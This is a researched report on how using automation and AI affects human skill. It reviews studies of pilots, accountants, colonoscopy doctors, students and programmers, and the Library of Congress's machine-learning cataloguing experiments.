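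If the audit suggests that checking should stop, the library needs good evidence that the software's error rate is low enough. In Lijo's example, checking is worthwhile only if the error rate is above 0.85 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below that threshold, the library would have to examine 352 outputs and find no errors.

A single audit can also go out of date. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of such aids dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they get used to the aid. They propose trials that introduce the aid to some people and withdraw it from others at staggered times, which would separate the effect of the aid from the effect of habit. A library is unlikely to run such a trial, but it can repeat its audit every few months and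 after each software update. An update that cuts the software's error rate from 10 to 2 per cent could make a useful check harmful, even if the cataloguer works exactly as before.

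## How trained people lose skills they no longer use

Repeated audits may show that a supervisor is catching fewer errors even though the software has not changed. One possible reason is skill decay, the gradual loss of an ability that a person no longer uses. Skill decay affects people who were once fully trained, unlike missed learning, in which a person never acquires the skill.

Losing a skill isn't always a problem. In *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, Penttinen argues that organisations have to let obsolete skills go if they want the benefits of automation. The loss becomes a problem when workers no longer understand a task well enough to take over if the automation fails but are still accountable for it, as supervisors are by definition.

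### Which skills fade first

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 study in which the psychologists Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots kept most of their hand-eye skills, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, if they had learned them well. Their cognitive skills got significantly worse, including recalling the steps of a procedure, keeping track of which steps they had done, picturing where the aircraft was, doing mental arithmetic and recognising that something was wrong.

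Flying rules reflect this difference. Pilots who haven't flown for almost two years are still allowed to fly alone by looking out of the window, but after six months without flying they are no longer allowed to fly by instruments, which takes more thought.

Overlearning means continuing to practise a skill after you can do it correctly. A pianist who stops at the first faultless performance of a piece will probably forget it sooner than one who plays it another fifty times. The 1971 results suggest that overlearning protects hand-eye skills much better than cognitive ones. Casner and colleagues say cognitive skills need frequent practice however well a person first learned them.

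That is a concern for office supervisors such as MEDLINE curators, whose skills are almost entirely cognitive. Twenty years of experience may protect a curator less than she expects. But her skills should fade more slowly than those of the pilots in 1971, because she still reads and corrects some records, while they had stopped flying altogether.

She may not notice the change, because her finished records look as good as ever while the software works. She can also easily see a correct term on the screen and believe she would have thought of it.

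### Lost ability and reduced effort

People can also do worse without a machine because they have stopped trying as hard. A cataloguer who is used to software catching her mistakes may read less carefully on a day when it is switched off, even though she could still do the job as well as before. Reminding her that nothing will catch her mistakes that day may be enough to fix this, whereas she would need weeks of practice if she had lost the ability.

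Her employer could tell whether she has lost the ability by testing her twice with the software off, once during ordinary work and once with plenty of time and a reward for accuracy. If she returns to her old standard in the second test, she still has the ability.

### Measuring the loss

In July 2026 Wang and Baiocchi proposed a precise measure of deskilling, which they call the *skilling effect*. In words, it is how well people perform without the aid after using it for a while, minus how well they would have performed at the same moment if they had never used it. If Y is the quality of the result and t is the moment when the aid is taken away, then

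skilling effect = average Y at t (aid until t, then none) − average Y at t (no aid at any time)

If people perform worse without the aid than they would have if they had never used it, that suggests deskilling, while better performance suggests that they learned something from the aid. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so researchers need a comparison group. Many studies instead compare people's unaided performance before and after they started using the aid, which can give the wrong answer.

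Suppose a records office tests its clerks without software in January, gives a random half of them the software, and tests everyone again without it in July. The table shows the percentage of documents they classify correctly in two scenarios, one where the documents become harder during the year and one where the clerks are fairly new and still improving.

| | All clerks, January | Software users, July | Non-users, July | Users' change since January | Skilling effect |
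|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents become harder | 80 | 74 | 73 | −6 | +1 |
| Clerks are still improving | 80 | 80 | 86 | 0 | −6 |

If the office had tested only the software users, it would have wrongly concluded that deskilling had occurred in the first case and missed actual deskilling in the second.

The staggered trials that Wang and Baiocchi recommend would control for harder documents, because people who have just lost the aid and people who have not yet had it would both face them. But the skilling effect does not distinguish lost ability from reduced effort, since either lowers performance. It also covers only the first decision after the aid disappears, when its absence may disrupt people's work. The trials would also record later decisions, so researchers could see whether people recover.

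### Pilots and accountants

Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots, who had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, in a Boeing 747 simulator at NASA. All had once received thorough training in flying by hand and navigating by radio beacons, but only two said they ever practised with the automatic aids fully off, and none still practised navigating by beacons alone.

The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up fairly well. On the approach to the airport area, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 1 of 48 cases when the autopilot was flying, and in 5 of 48 when they flew by hand from the basic instruments. That difference could be due to chance. Pilots who said they had practised recently did not do measurably better than the others.

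The pilots had more trouble when they had to navigate without the flight computer, which normally works out the route and tracks the aircraft's position. They missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, only slightly more often than in the hand-flying test, but by an average of 4,686 feet compared with 732. They also had difficulty recognising instrument failures after the researchers secretly disabled the system that normally reports them.

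About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time when the autopilot was flying and 7 per cent of the time when they flew by hand from the basic instruments. Pilots' performance on the cognitive tasks was associated with how much their minds wandered while they used the automation. Casner and colleagues conclude that pilots may keep their cognitive skills if they stay engaged in supervising the automation.

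If that is right, careful checking would help preserve the skill it depends on. But the evidence comes from 16 volunteers tested on one day, and pilots with weaker navigation skills may simply find it harder to follow what the automation is doing. Nobody had tested these pilots on the same tasks years earlier, so the experiment can't measure how much skill they had lost. Some of their mistakes may have come from using old-fashioned equipment near an airport that most of them had never flown to.

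*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar case in office work, at an IT services firm whose managers decided to stop using fixed-assets software. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports that the firm's accountants had used the software continuously for more than a decade. When it was gone, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, and they and the firm had to find ways to cope with the disruption. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call the hidden loss of skill latent deskilling.

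The software did not use AI, so a tool doesn't have to be advanced to have this effect. The accountants' work also resembles cataloguing much more than flying does. The case is good evidence that skilled office workers can lose routine knowledge without anyone noticing, but a single case can't reliably show how much they lose or how fast.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known measurement of skill loss with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

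In late 2021 four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen during colonoscopies. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the system was in use on some days but not on others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared 795 colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the system arrived with 648 from the following three months, all done without AI. The same 19 doctors performed both sets. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

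The adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower. The rate fell at all four centres, but most of the drop came from the two that started highest, which went from 39.7 to 27.6 per cent and from 29.4 to 21.0 per cent. Budzyń and colleagues accept that these two may have had an unusually good few months before they began using AI. In that case, though, the two lower centres should have been as likely to rise as to fall.

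#### Different patients

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers differences between the two groups of patients a major concern. The second group was younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and younger people have fewer adenomas. But age can explain only a little of the drop. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8 per cent of younger ones. Age alone would lower the detection rate by six points only if the share of patients aged 60 or over fell by about 29 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with a three-year change in the median. Budzyń and colleagues also point out that the second group included more men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the rate.

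Unrecorded differences between the earlier and later patients are harder to rule out. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients. In January 2022 Poland suspended its national screening programme, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The analysis included 795 colonoscopies from before the AI system arrived and 1,382 from afterwards, counting those done with AI. The extra patients may have been healthier in ways that age and sex don't capture. Budzyń and colleagues list the suspension as a possible source of error.

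#### Missing withdrawal times

Doctors do most of their searching while they slowly pull the camera back out, and a doctor who hurries will miss more. Zhou notes that the study did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera. This is a serious gap because the centres were seeing many more patients. The doctors may have been rushing because they were busy, in which case the AI would have had nothing to do with the drop. They may also have sped up because the AI had made them less careful. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the missing times as a limitation but had no data to settle the matter.

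#### Secondary outcomes

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports another objection, that other measures did not decline significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had lost skill. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.071).

This objection is weaker than it sounds. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy is the detection rate multiplied by the number found in each patient who had any:

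before: 0.284 × 1.91 ≈ 0.54

after: 0.224 × 1.92 ≈ 0.43

This measure fell by a fifth, as the detection rate did, but the drop was not statistically significant because the number of adenomas varies so much from patient to patient.

The result for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, is better evidence against a serious loss of skill. Doctors found 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after. But these rates are based on only about 50 advanced adenomas in the first period and 40 in the second, and the confidence interval includes a fall of nearly half. If the doctors became worse at finding adenomas, they probably missed mostly small ones.

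#### Ability or effort

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the study, suggest that doctors may have moved their attention rather than lost it. If the AI reliably points out growths, a doctor might spend less time scanning each image and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. It is a reasonable idea, but the study contains no measure of how thoroughly the doctors exposed the bowel, so there is no evidence that they gained anything in exchange.

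Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI, which describes reduced effort more than lost ability. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on, and another in which physicians became worse at finding breast cancer when they expected AI support. Neither experiment shows that a skill had faded. They also argue that the drop was not just a change over time, because such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in skill within a few months. But that reasoning also makes it unlikely that the doctors lost much ability in three months of using AI on some of their patients.

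On days when the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of colonoscopies, more than on days when it was off but less than before they had it. The second difference could be due to chance. Otherwise, the doctors' own searching may have become so much worse that the AI couldn't make up for it, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been in more of a hurry. Observing a few similar centres without AI over the same months would have helped to separate these explanations.

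Budzyń and colleagues also argue that earlier trials, which found that AI raised detection rates, exaggerated the benefit if the doctors in them did worse than usual on their patients without AI. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking, for each trial, whether the doctors working without AI had been using it on other patients.

In December 2025 Budzyń and two co-authors replied to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents. They described their study as designed to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real. Their reply did not discuss the withdrawal times or the secondary outcomes, but its description of the study is fair. The drop is probably more than chance, but its cause has not been established, and the popular summary that AI made doctors lose their skills in three months goes well beyond the evidence.

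### Later studies in Japan and Norway

Two later studies of colonoscopy found no decline. In one of them, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed a Japanese centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. They analysed 4,712 patients, matched so that those examined with and without AI were similar. Doctors who already had high detection rates improved in the rooms without AI, and those with low rates stayed about the same.

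Doctors may improve over three years anyway, so the study could have missed a loss of the kind in the second row of the records-office table. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the results reassuring, while noting that they come from a single centre and that the team included developers of the AI system. (It also says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, but that study had only experienced ones.)

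Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, note that doctors in the Japanese results found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, and suggest that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answers that the numbers are small, that the cancers were too large for AI to make much difference to finding them, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in some unmeasured way. The exchange isn't directly about skill loss, but it illustrates a limit of the detection rate, which counts a tiny growth the same as a dangerous one, so a doctor's rate could stay level while they became worse at finding dangerous growths.

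In a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after the AI was completely removed. They measured how often the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after its removal. Three of the six had a higher rate at the end than at the start, and three had a lower one. The seven less experienced doctors showed no significant decline either.

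Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may wear off once the AI is gone. That would fit reduced effort better than lost ability. Their explanation fits the Japanese results less well, because those doctors also worked both with and without AI throughout, and their detection did not decline.

The difference between Norway and Poland may have more mundane explanations. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they never came to depend on it. The Norwegian measure also left out polyps under 5 millimetres, and those may be the ones the Polish doctors began to miss. The Norwegian study was also too small to rule out a drop like the Polish one, since its confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows for a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent. Both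 studies compared the same doctors before and after they used AI, with no comparison group that never used it.

The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence on skill retention after exposure to medical AI. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* also considered the Norwegian trial and calls the findings inconsistent, which is the better description. Experienced doctors in some workplaces may do somewhat worse without AI during periods when they use it regularly, but there is no good evidence yet that the decline lasts.

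### What workers say about their own skills

Lenharo cites a survey of US health-care workers, published in June 2026, in which 70 per cent of nurses and 77 per cent of physicians said they were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. These figures measure worry, which can come from what people have read as much as from what they have noticed at work.

Surveys that ask whether people feel they have already lost skill are only a little better, because most people cannot tell. The Polish doctors performed an average of 34 colonoscopies each without AI in the second period. A typical doctor would have found adenomas in about ten of those patients at the old detection rate and about eight at the new one. No doctor could notice a difference of two patients over three months, especially since a missed adenoma gives no sign. A survey could therefore have found that these doctors felt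 no loss even if their skill had declined, or that many were alarmed even if the detection rate had fallen because of a change in patients.

This is why even a flawed measurement of unaided performance is better evidence of skill loss than a large survey. The cause inferred from the Polish figures might be wrong, but the figures do record what the doctors found. A survey is more useful for finding out which tasks workers no longer feel able to do alone, so that their employer can test those first.

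## What happens to learning when beginners work with AI

The experienced doctors, pilots and accountants already had skills that they could lose. When beginners fail to learn a skill, it is harder for an employer to detect, because there is no earlier performance to compare theirs with.

### How routine work teaches

Before the records office bought its software, a new clerk learned the categories by using them. When she chose the wrong one, a senior colleague sent the document back and explained why. Once she could handle ordinary invoices, the colleague started giving her awkward documents, such as a letter that amended a contract.

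Choosing a category makes a beginner recall the alternatives and notice what she doesn't know. Her mistakes show what she has misunderstood, and corrections fix those misunderstandings. Harder cases teach her where one category ends and the next begins.

When software suggests a document's category, a beginner starts from that answer instead of working it out herself. She makes few mistakes of her own, so her colleague has little reason to correct her. If the software also files the routine documents by itself, she meets the hard cases without having practised on easy ones.

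A beginner's finished work may not show whether she is learning. Suppose the software is right 95 per cent of the time, an experienced clerk working alone 90 per cent, and a beginner working alone 60 per cent. A beginner who approves every proposal scores 95 per cent from her first day, and she would still score 95 per cent after five years even if she had learned nothing.

*AI as Teammate* cites a doctor in training who struggled to explain the reasoning behind their "flawless" AI-generated note. The paper also warns of "mis-skilling", in which a learner picks up a flawed method that looks like competence. Crowston told Lenharo that people who perform well with AI without learning are "borrowing skills from the AI".

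### Better practice, worse tests

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) tested nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, the pupils practised on a set of problems, and then they took a closed-book exam on similar ones. Some classes practised with only their textbook and notes. Others used either a chatbot based on GPT-4 or a guided tutor based on the same model. The researchers gave the tutor the correct solutions and told it to offer hints without giving away the answer.

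| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Guided tutor | 65% | 32% |

These scores allow for differences in the pupils' earlier grades. The chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the tutor by 127 per cent. In the exam, pupils who had used the chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had used only textbooks, a difference of about five marks out of 100. Pupils who had used the tutor scored about the same as the textbook group.

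When the researchers asked the chatbot the pupils' most common question, "What is the answer?", it gave the right one only 51 per cent of the time. Its errors might have misled the pupils, but their exam results were not clearly worse on the kinds of problem it most often got wrong. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils did worse mainly because they had used the chatbot as a "crutch". That seems right, although the tutor was also more accurate than the chatbot, so the experiment can't show that hints alone made the difference.

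The pupils misjudged what they had learned. Those who used the chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who used the tutor thought it had improved their exam performance. Trainees' own opinions are therefore a poor test of whether they are learning.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied adults learning something new for work. They gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. None of the participants had used Trio before, but they were not beginners at programming. More than half had been programming for at least seven years, although Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the group as mostly junior.

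Everyone had up to 35 minutes and could search the web. Half also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. This gap of 17 percentage points is much larger than the one in Bastani's study, where 17 per cent amounted to five marks. The AI users were not significantly faster on average, but all of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

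The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is what someone supervising an AI programmer has to do. This is probably because people without AI made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical AI user. Many of the extra errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, which the quiz tested. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison of question types, so it is less reliable than the overall result.

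They also watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the AI assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked it to write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
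| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69 per cent on the quiz, roughly the same as people without AI. The 12 in the first three rows averaged about 33 per cent. The participants chose how to use the assistant, so this gap doesn't establish that asking for explanations protects learning. Better programmers may be more likely to ask about concepts, and might have done well anyway.

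### Giving up sooner

Beginners also learn less if they stop trying when a problem gets difficult. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In two of them, participants worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems, and some participants had an AI assistant that knew the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem without penalty.

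In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57 per cent of the final problems and skipped 20 per cent, compared with 74 per cent solved and 11 per cent skipped among those who had worked alone. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. AI helped weaker participants meet that threshold, so more of them remained in the AI group.

The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available. The gap shrank, with people who had used AI solving 71 per cent of the problems and the others 77 per cent. Those who had used AI skipped 10 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for the others, but this difference could be due to chance. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used AI solved 76 per cent of the final problems and skipped 8 per cent, while the others solved 89 per cent and skipped 1 per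 cent. The evidence that people perform worse after using AI is therefore fairly consistent, but the evidence that they give up sooner is weaker.

In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints. People who had the AI but ignored it solved 89 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for people who never had it. Ignoring the AI can't have taught them fractions, so people who used it differently probably also differed in ability or motivation, even though their scores on the earlier test were similar.

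The participants in the fraction experiments could already do simple fractions, and their pay did not depend on their answers, so a drop after about 15 minutes probably reflects reduced effort more than missed learning. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take. If this happened every day at work, beginners would get less practice. But the researchers tested people immediately, so they do not know whether the effect lasts even a few hours.

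In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people put six objects in order using a set of clues. During a 20-minute practice period, some participants could ask a simulated AI to reveal the position of one object. A solved puzzle earned one point, and either 0.1 or 0.18 points were deducted for each request. People asked for help about twice as often when the deduction was smaller.

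Everyone then worked alone. People who had never been offered help placed 1.95 more objects correctly per minute than before practice, compared with 1.66 more for those offered expensive help and 1.32 more for those offered cheap help. We would expect this order if cheap help replaces learning, but the statistical evidence for a difference between cheap help and none is weak. All three groups were about equally accurate at the end, but people who had been offered cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those offered none.

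The share of time people spent reasoning before asking for help predicted how much they improved, but the number of requests they made did not. This is only a correlation, since people chose when to ask. Wu and colleagues also found that people performed better with AI than they later did alone, so an employer who judges trainees by their assisted work will probably overrate them.

### Beginners who learned with AI

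Crowston and Bolici left open whether novices who work with AI learn to do the task without it. One study they drew on, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), provides some evidence that they do. It examined more than 5,000 customer support agents and an AI system that suggested replies during their chats with customers. After two months, new agents with the system resolved 2.5 problems an hour, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

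Those agents might have been relying on the system without learning from it, so the researchers looked at how they performed when it broke down. During outages a month after agents first got the suggestions, they were hardly any faster than before they had the system. After three months of use, they handled chats faster even when it was down. The improvement was large among agents who had followed many suggestions and absent among those who had mostly ignored them.

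The breakdowns were rare, did not happen at random, and may have coincided with unusual chats. Chats were 15 to 25 per cent shorter during breakdowns than before the agents had AI, but only 10 to 15 per cent shorter when the system was working. Agents are unlikely to be better without help than with it, so something other than learning must explain some of the apparent gain during breakdowns. The researchers also had no record of whether these chats solved the customer's problem. The growth in the effect over time is better evidence of learning, because easier chats during breakdowns would not obviously produce it.

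*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), a randomised experiment, found a smaller but clearer benefit. In it, 211 undergraduates spent up to 35 minutes learning about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and writing an essay about it. All then took a test without AI. Those who had been allowed to use AI for the essay scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. The test had only five questions, so the first gain amounts to one extra correct answer for every three students.

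*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) describes another experiment, by Karny and colleagues, in which AI improved people's decisions while they had it but had no detectable effect afterwards. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people in which mathematics help written by ChatGPT produced learning gains of 17 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for people who had no help.

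### Why the results differ

The results seem to depend largely on whether the AI takes over the work the learner needs to practise. The Turkish pupils could get the chatbot to solve the same kinds of problem they would face in the exam. The undergraduates were tested on facts and concepts, while the AI could save them time on drafting. Students with AI spent 12 per cent less time writing and 10 per cent more time reading and searching for information.

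That can't be the whole explanation, because a week later the students who had been allowed AI also wrote somewhat better essays without it, even though they had spent less time writing. They may have learned from examples, as the customer support agents may have learned by sending replies modelled on those of their best colleagues. A good example can teach someone how to write or talk to a customer, but the answer to a fraction problem teaches very little about solving the next one.

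The timing of help probably matters too. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, describes a three-month study of chess clubs in which players who could ask an AI tutor for help at any time improved by 30 per cent, while those who received only controlled, automatic help improved by 64 per cent. *Generative AI at Work* also cites an experiment in which attempting mathematics problems before seeing an AI's response helped students learn. Both results fit the idea that people should try a problem before getting help, though both groups of chess players improved.

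Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, proposes feedback as another difference. An agent who sends a suggested reply soon sees how the customer responds, while a pupil who copies a solution may skip the practice. Tsipursky presents this as a hypothesis, because neither study varied the feedback. If it is right, the records office is a poor place to learn with AI, because a clerk who approves a wrong category hears about it only if somebody later fails to find the document.

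Most of the experiments tested people within about an hour of using AI. Trattner points out that easier practice can improve performance at first without producing the best long-term memory, so an early test may overstate or understate what people retain. But the timing of the tests doesn't fully explain why the results disagree. The undergraduates kept most of their gains a week later, while Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by André Barcaui that found lasting losses among undergraduates who had used AI for coursework.

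The longest study that Trattner describes used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils. It estimated that AI raised their homework marks but lowered their closed-book exam marks. The study did not assign AI at random, so its estimates depend on assumptions about how pupils who adopted AI at different times would have done without it.

None of these explanations is settled. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found that neither the type of task nor the length of the study reliably changed GenAI's effect on learning.

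The comparison group also matters. A beginner who learns less with AI than someone working by hand may still learn more than someone who gets no practice. She might also see more cases in a day with AI, which could make up for learning less from each. Shen and Tamkin removed that advantage by cutting the number of tasks from five to two, so that AI users would not meet more concepts by working faster.

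### Where future supervisors will come from

Bainbridge's concern about the next generation of supervisors also applies to hiring. Suppose the records office has six experienced clerks. With the new software it needs only three, so it stops hiring beginners. When the remaining three retire, the office has to hire either beginners or experienced clerks from other offices. If those offices have also stopped hiring beginners, few experienced clerks may be available. Each office has an incentive to leave the training to others, since a clerk it trains can take a job somewhere else.

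Rinta-Kahila told Lenharo that future programmers without hands-on experience "may not understand the foundations of coding that well at all", and expects similar problems in accounting and law. Shen and Tamkin predict that companies may come to rely on people who never learned to find errors in AI-written code to check it.

These are forecasts. The experiments measured learning over a single session or, in a few cases, over weeks or months. No study described here followed beginners through years of AI-assisted work and then tested them as supervisors. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why this evidence is missing. Experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale, while records of AI use in the economy mostly show people using skills they already have. The paper does not claim that AI has been shown to erode learning at scale.

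The forecasts assume that beginners who fall behind early never catch up, but a programmer who learned less from two tasks might learn the rest from the next fifty. However, Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents that do the whole task to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because people at least had to think about what to ask the assistant.

Another assumption is that future supervisors will need the same experience as today's. Perhaps a clerk could learn to spot wrong categories by studying examples of them, without classifying thousands of documents herself. An employer could test this by having some new clerks work by hand for six months while others start with the software, then asking both groups to find the same set of errors.

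## Cataloguing and reference work in libraries

MEDLINE's indexers mainly decided what an article was about. Library cataloguers decide that too, and make several other decisions that vary widely in difficulty. Libraries gave some of this work to less specialised staff decades before they considered using AI for it.

### The decisions in a catalogue record

In *Toward Piloting Computational Description*, the Library of Congress, in effect the national library of the United States, describes how its staff catalogue an e-book. The cataloguer first looks for an existing record. If there isn't one, they transcribe the title, the publisher's name and the date. This is mostly copying, although title pages vary so much in design that software can confuse the title with the author.

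Next, the cataloguer identifies the author using the library's name authority file, which sets one form of each author's name so that readers can find all of that author's books together. If the file lists several people called Maria Garcia, the cataloguer uses details such as a birth date, middle name or profession to pick the right one. The book may not contain enough information to decide.

To choose subjects, the cataloguer reads the introduction or the publisher's summary, works out what the book is about, and describes it with Library of Congress Subject Headings. This controlled vocabulary has about 450,000 subjects, and most records should have fewer than five. A book can be about something that none of its words name, so searching the text for likely terms isn't enough. Finally, the cataloguer gives the book a class number, which groups it with other books on its main subject. A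 cataloguer who misjudges the main subject will probably get the class number wrong as well.

### Copy cataloguing

Most libraries skip these decisions for most books because another library has already made them. The Library of Congress began selling printed catalogue cards in 1901. In 1971 the Ohio network that became OCLC, now a worldwide library cooperative, started letting libraries share records online. An assistant could find a record, check that it described the right edition, and copy it into the local catalogue. Professional cataloguers increasingly concentrated on books that nobody had catalogued yet.

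Librarians disagreed about how cataloguing networks affected their profession. Ruth Hafter argued in *Academic Librarians and Cataloging Networks* (1986) that the networks were eroding cataloguers' professional standing. Others argued that hundreds of libraries had been wasting skilled work by cataloguing the same book, and that cataloguers could now spend their time on difficult material or helping readers.

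Both sides could be right, because the typical cataloguing job came to need less skill while the remaining professionals had a harder mix of books. But libraries could use the savings to employ fewer cataloguers, so shared records did not guarantee anyone more interesting work. None of this shows that individual cataloguers lost ability.

A copy cataloguer normally relies on someone else having examined the book. If software chose the headings and somebody approved them without looking, every library that copies the record relies on a check that nobody made. Schumann, Kühler and Mergel (2026), in *Exploring Computational Descriptions for Metadata Creation for E-Books*, interviewed people involved in the Library of Congress's AI experiments in early 2024. The Library sends its finished records to OCLC for other libraries to download. It had not yet decided whether to tell those libraries that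 machine learning had produced a record, or how confident the software had been.

### The Library of Congress experiments

The Library of Congress's experiments with machine learning for cataloguing began in August 2022, after a large backlog of uncatalogued e-books had built up. Saccucci and Potter (2025) report in *Assessing Machine Learning for Cataloging at the Library of Congress* that they gave a contractor about 23,000 e-books with their existing records. More than half came from the Cataloging in Publication programme, in which the Library catalogues books before publishers release them.

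The Library of Congress' *Exploring Computational Description* lists five kinds of open-source software that the contractor tested. One was designed to extract bibliographic details from scientific papers, and another, Annif, assigns subject headings. The other three looked for titles, names and similar details in the text, and one also used the position and size of words on the page. Near the end, the contractor also briefly tried two language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

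The Library set a threshold of 95 per cent on the F-score, the measure that combines precision and recall. In an interview published as *Could Artificial Intelligence Help Catalog Thousands of Digital Library Books?* (2024), Saccucci said that only one field reached it, the control number that the Library assigns to each record. The main results from the first two phases were:

| Part of the record | Result |
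|---|---|
| Control number | Over 95% |
| Title and author | 65% to 99%, depending on the account |
| Date | 50% or less |
| Genre | Under 30% in the first phase |
| Subject headings, Annif | 35% |
| Subject headings, language models | 26% (F-score) |
| All subject fields, second phase | 46% (exact matches) |

The Library's figures for how well software handles titles and authors conflict. Its final presentation on the first phase puts typical performance at 65 to 80 per cent, while its summary of the same phase gives over 95 per cent and its project page about 85. *Results of AI Experimentation for Cataloging at the Library of Congress* (Saccucci and Potter, 2025) reports up to 99 per cent. Differences between the tests may partly explain the conflict, since the first phase used marked-up extracts, whereas the second used whole books and required complete, valid records. In all the accounts,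 software handles titles and authors far better than subjects.

The figures may also overstate how well the software performs. Many e-books contain cataloguing data supplied before publication, which usually includes subject headings and a class number. The Library of Congress lists as an open question how much the language models relied on this data. It also warns that the catalogue records may have been in the models' training data. A model that copies existing cataloguing will be less useful for a book that nobody has catalogued.

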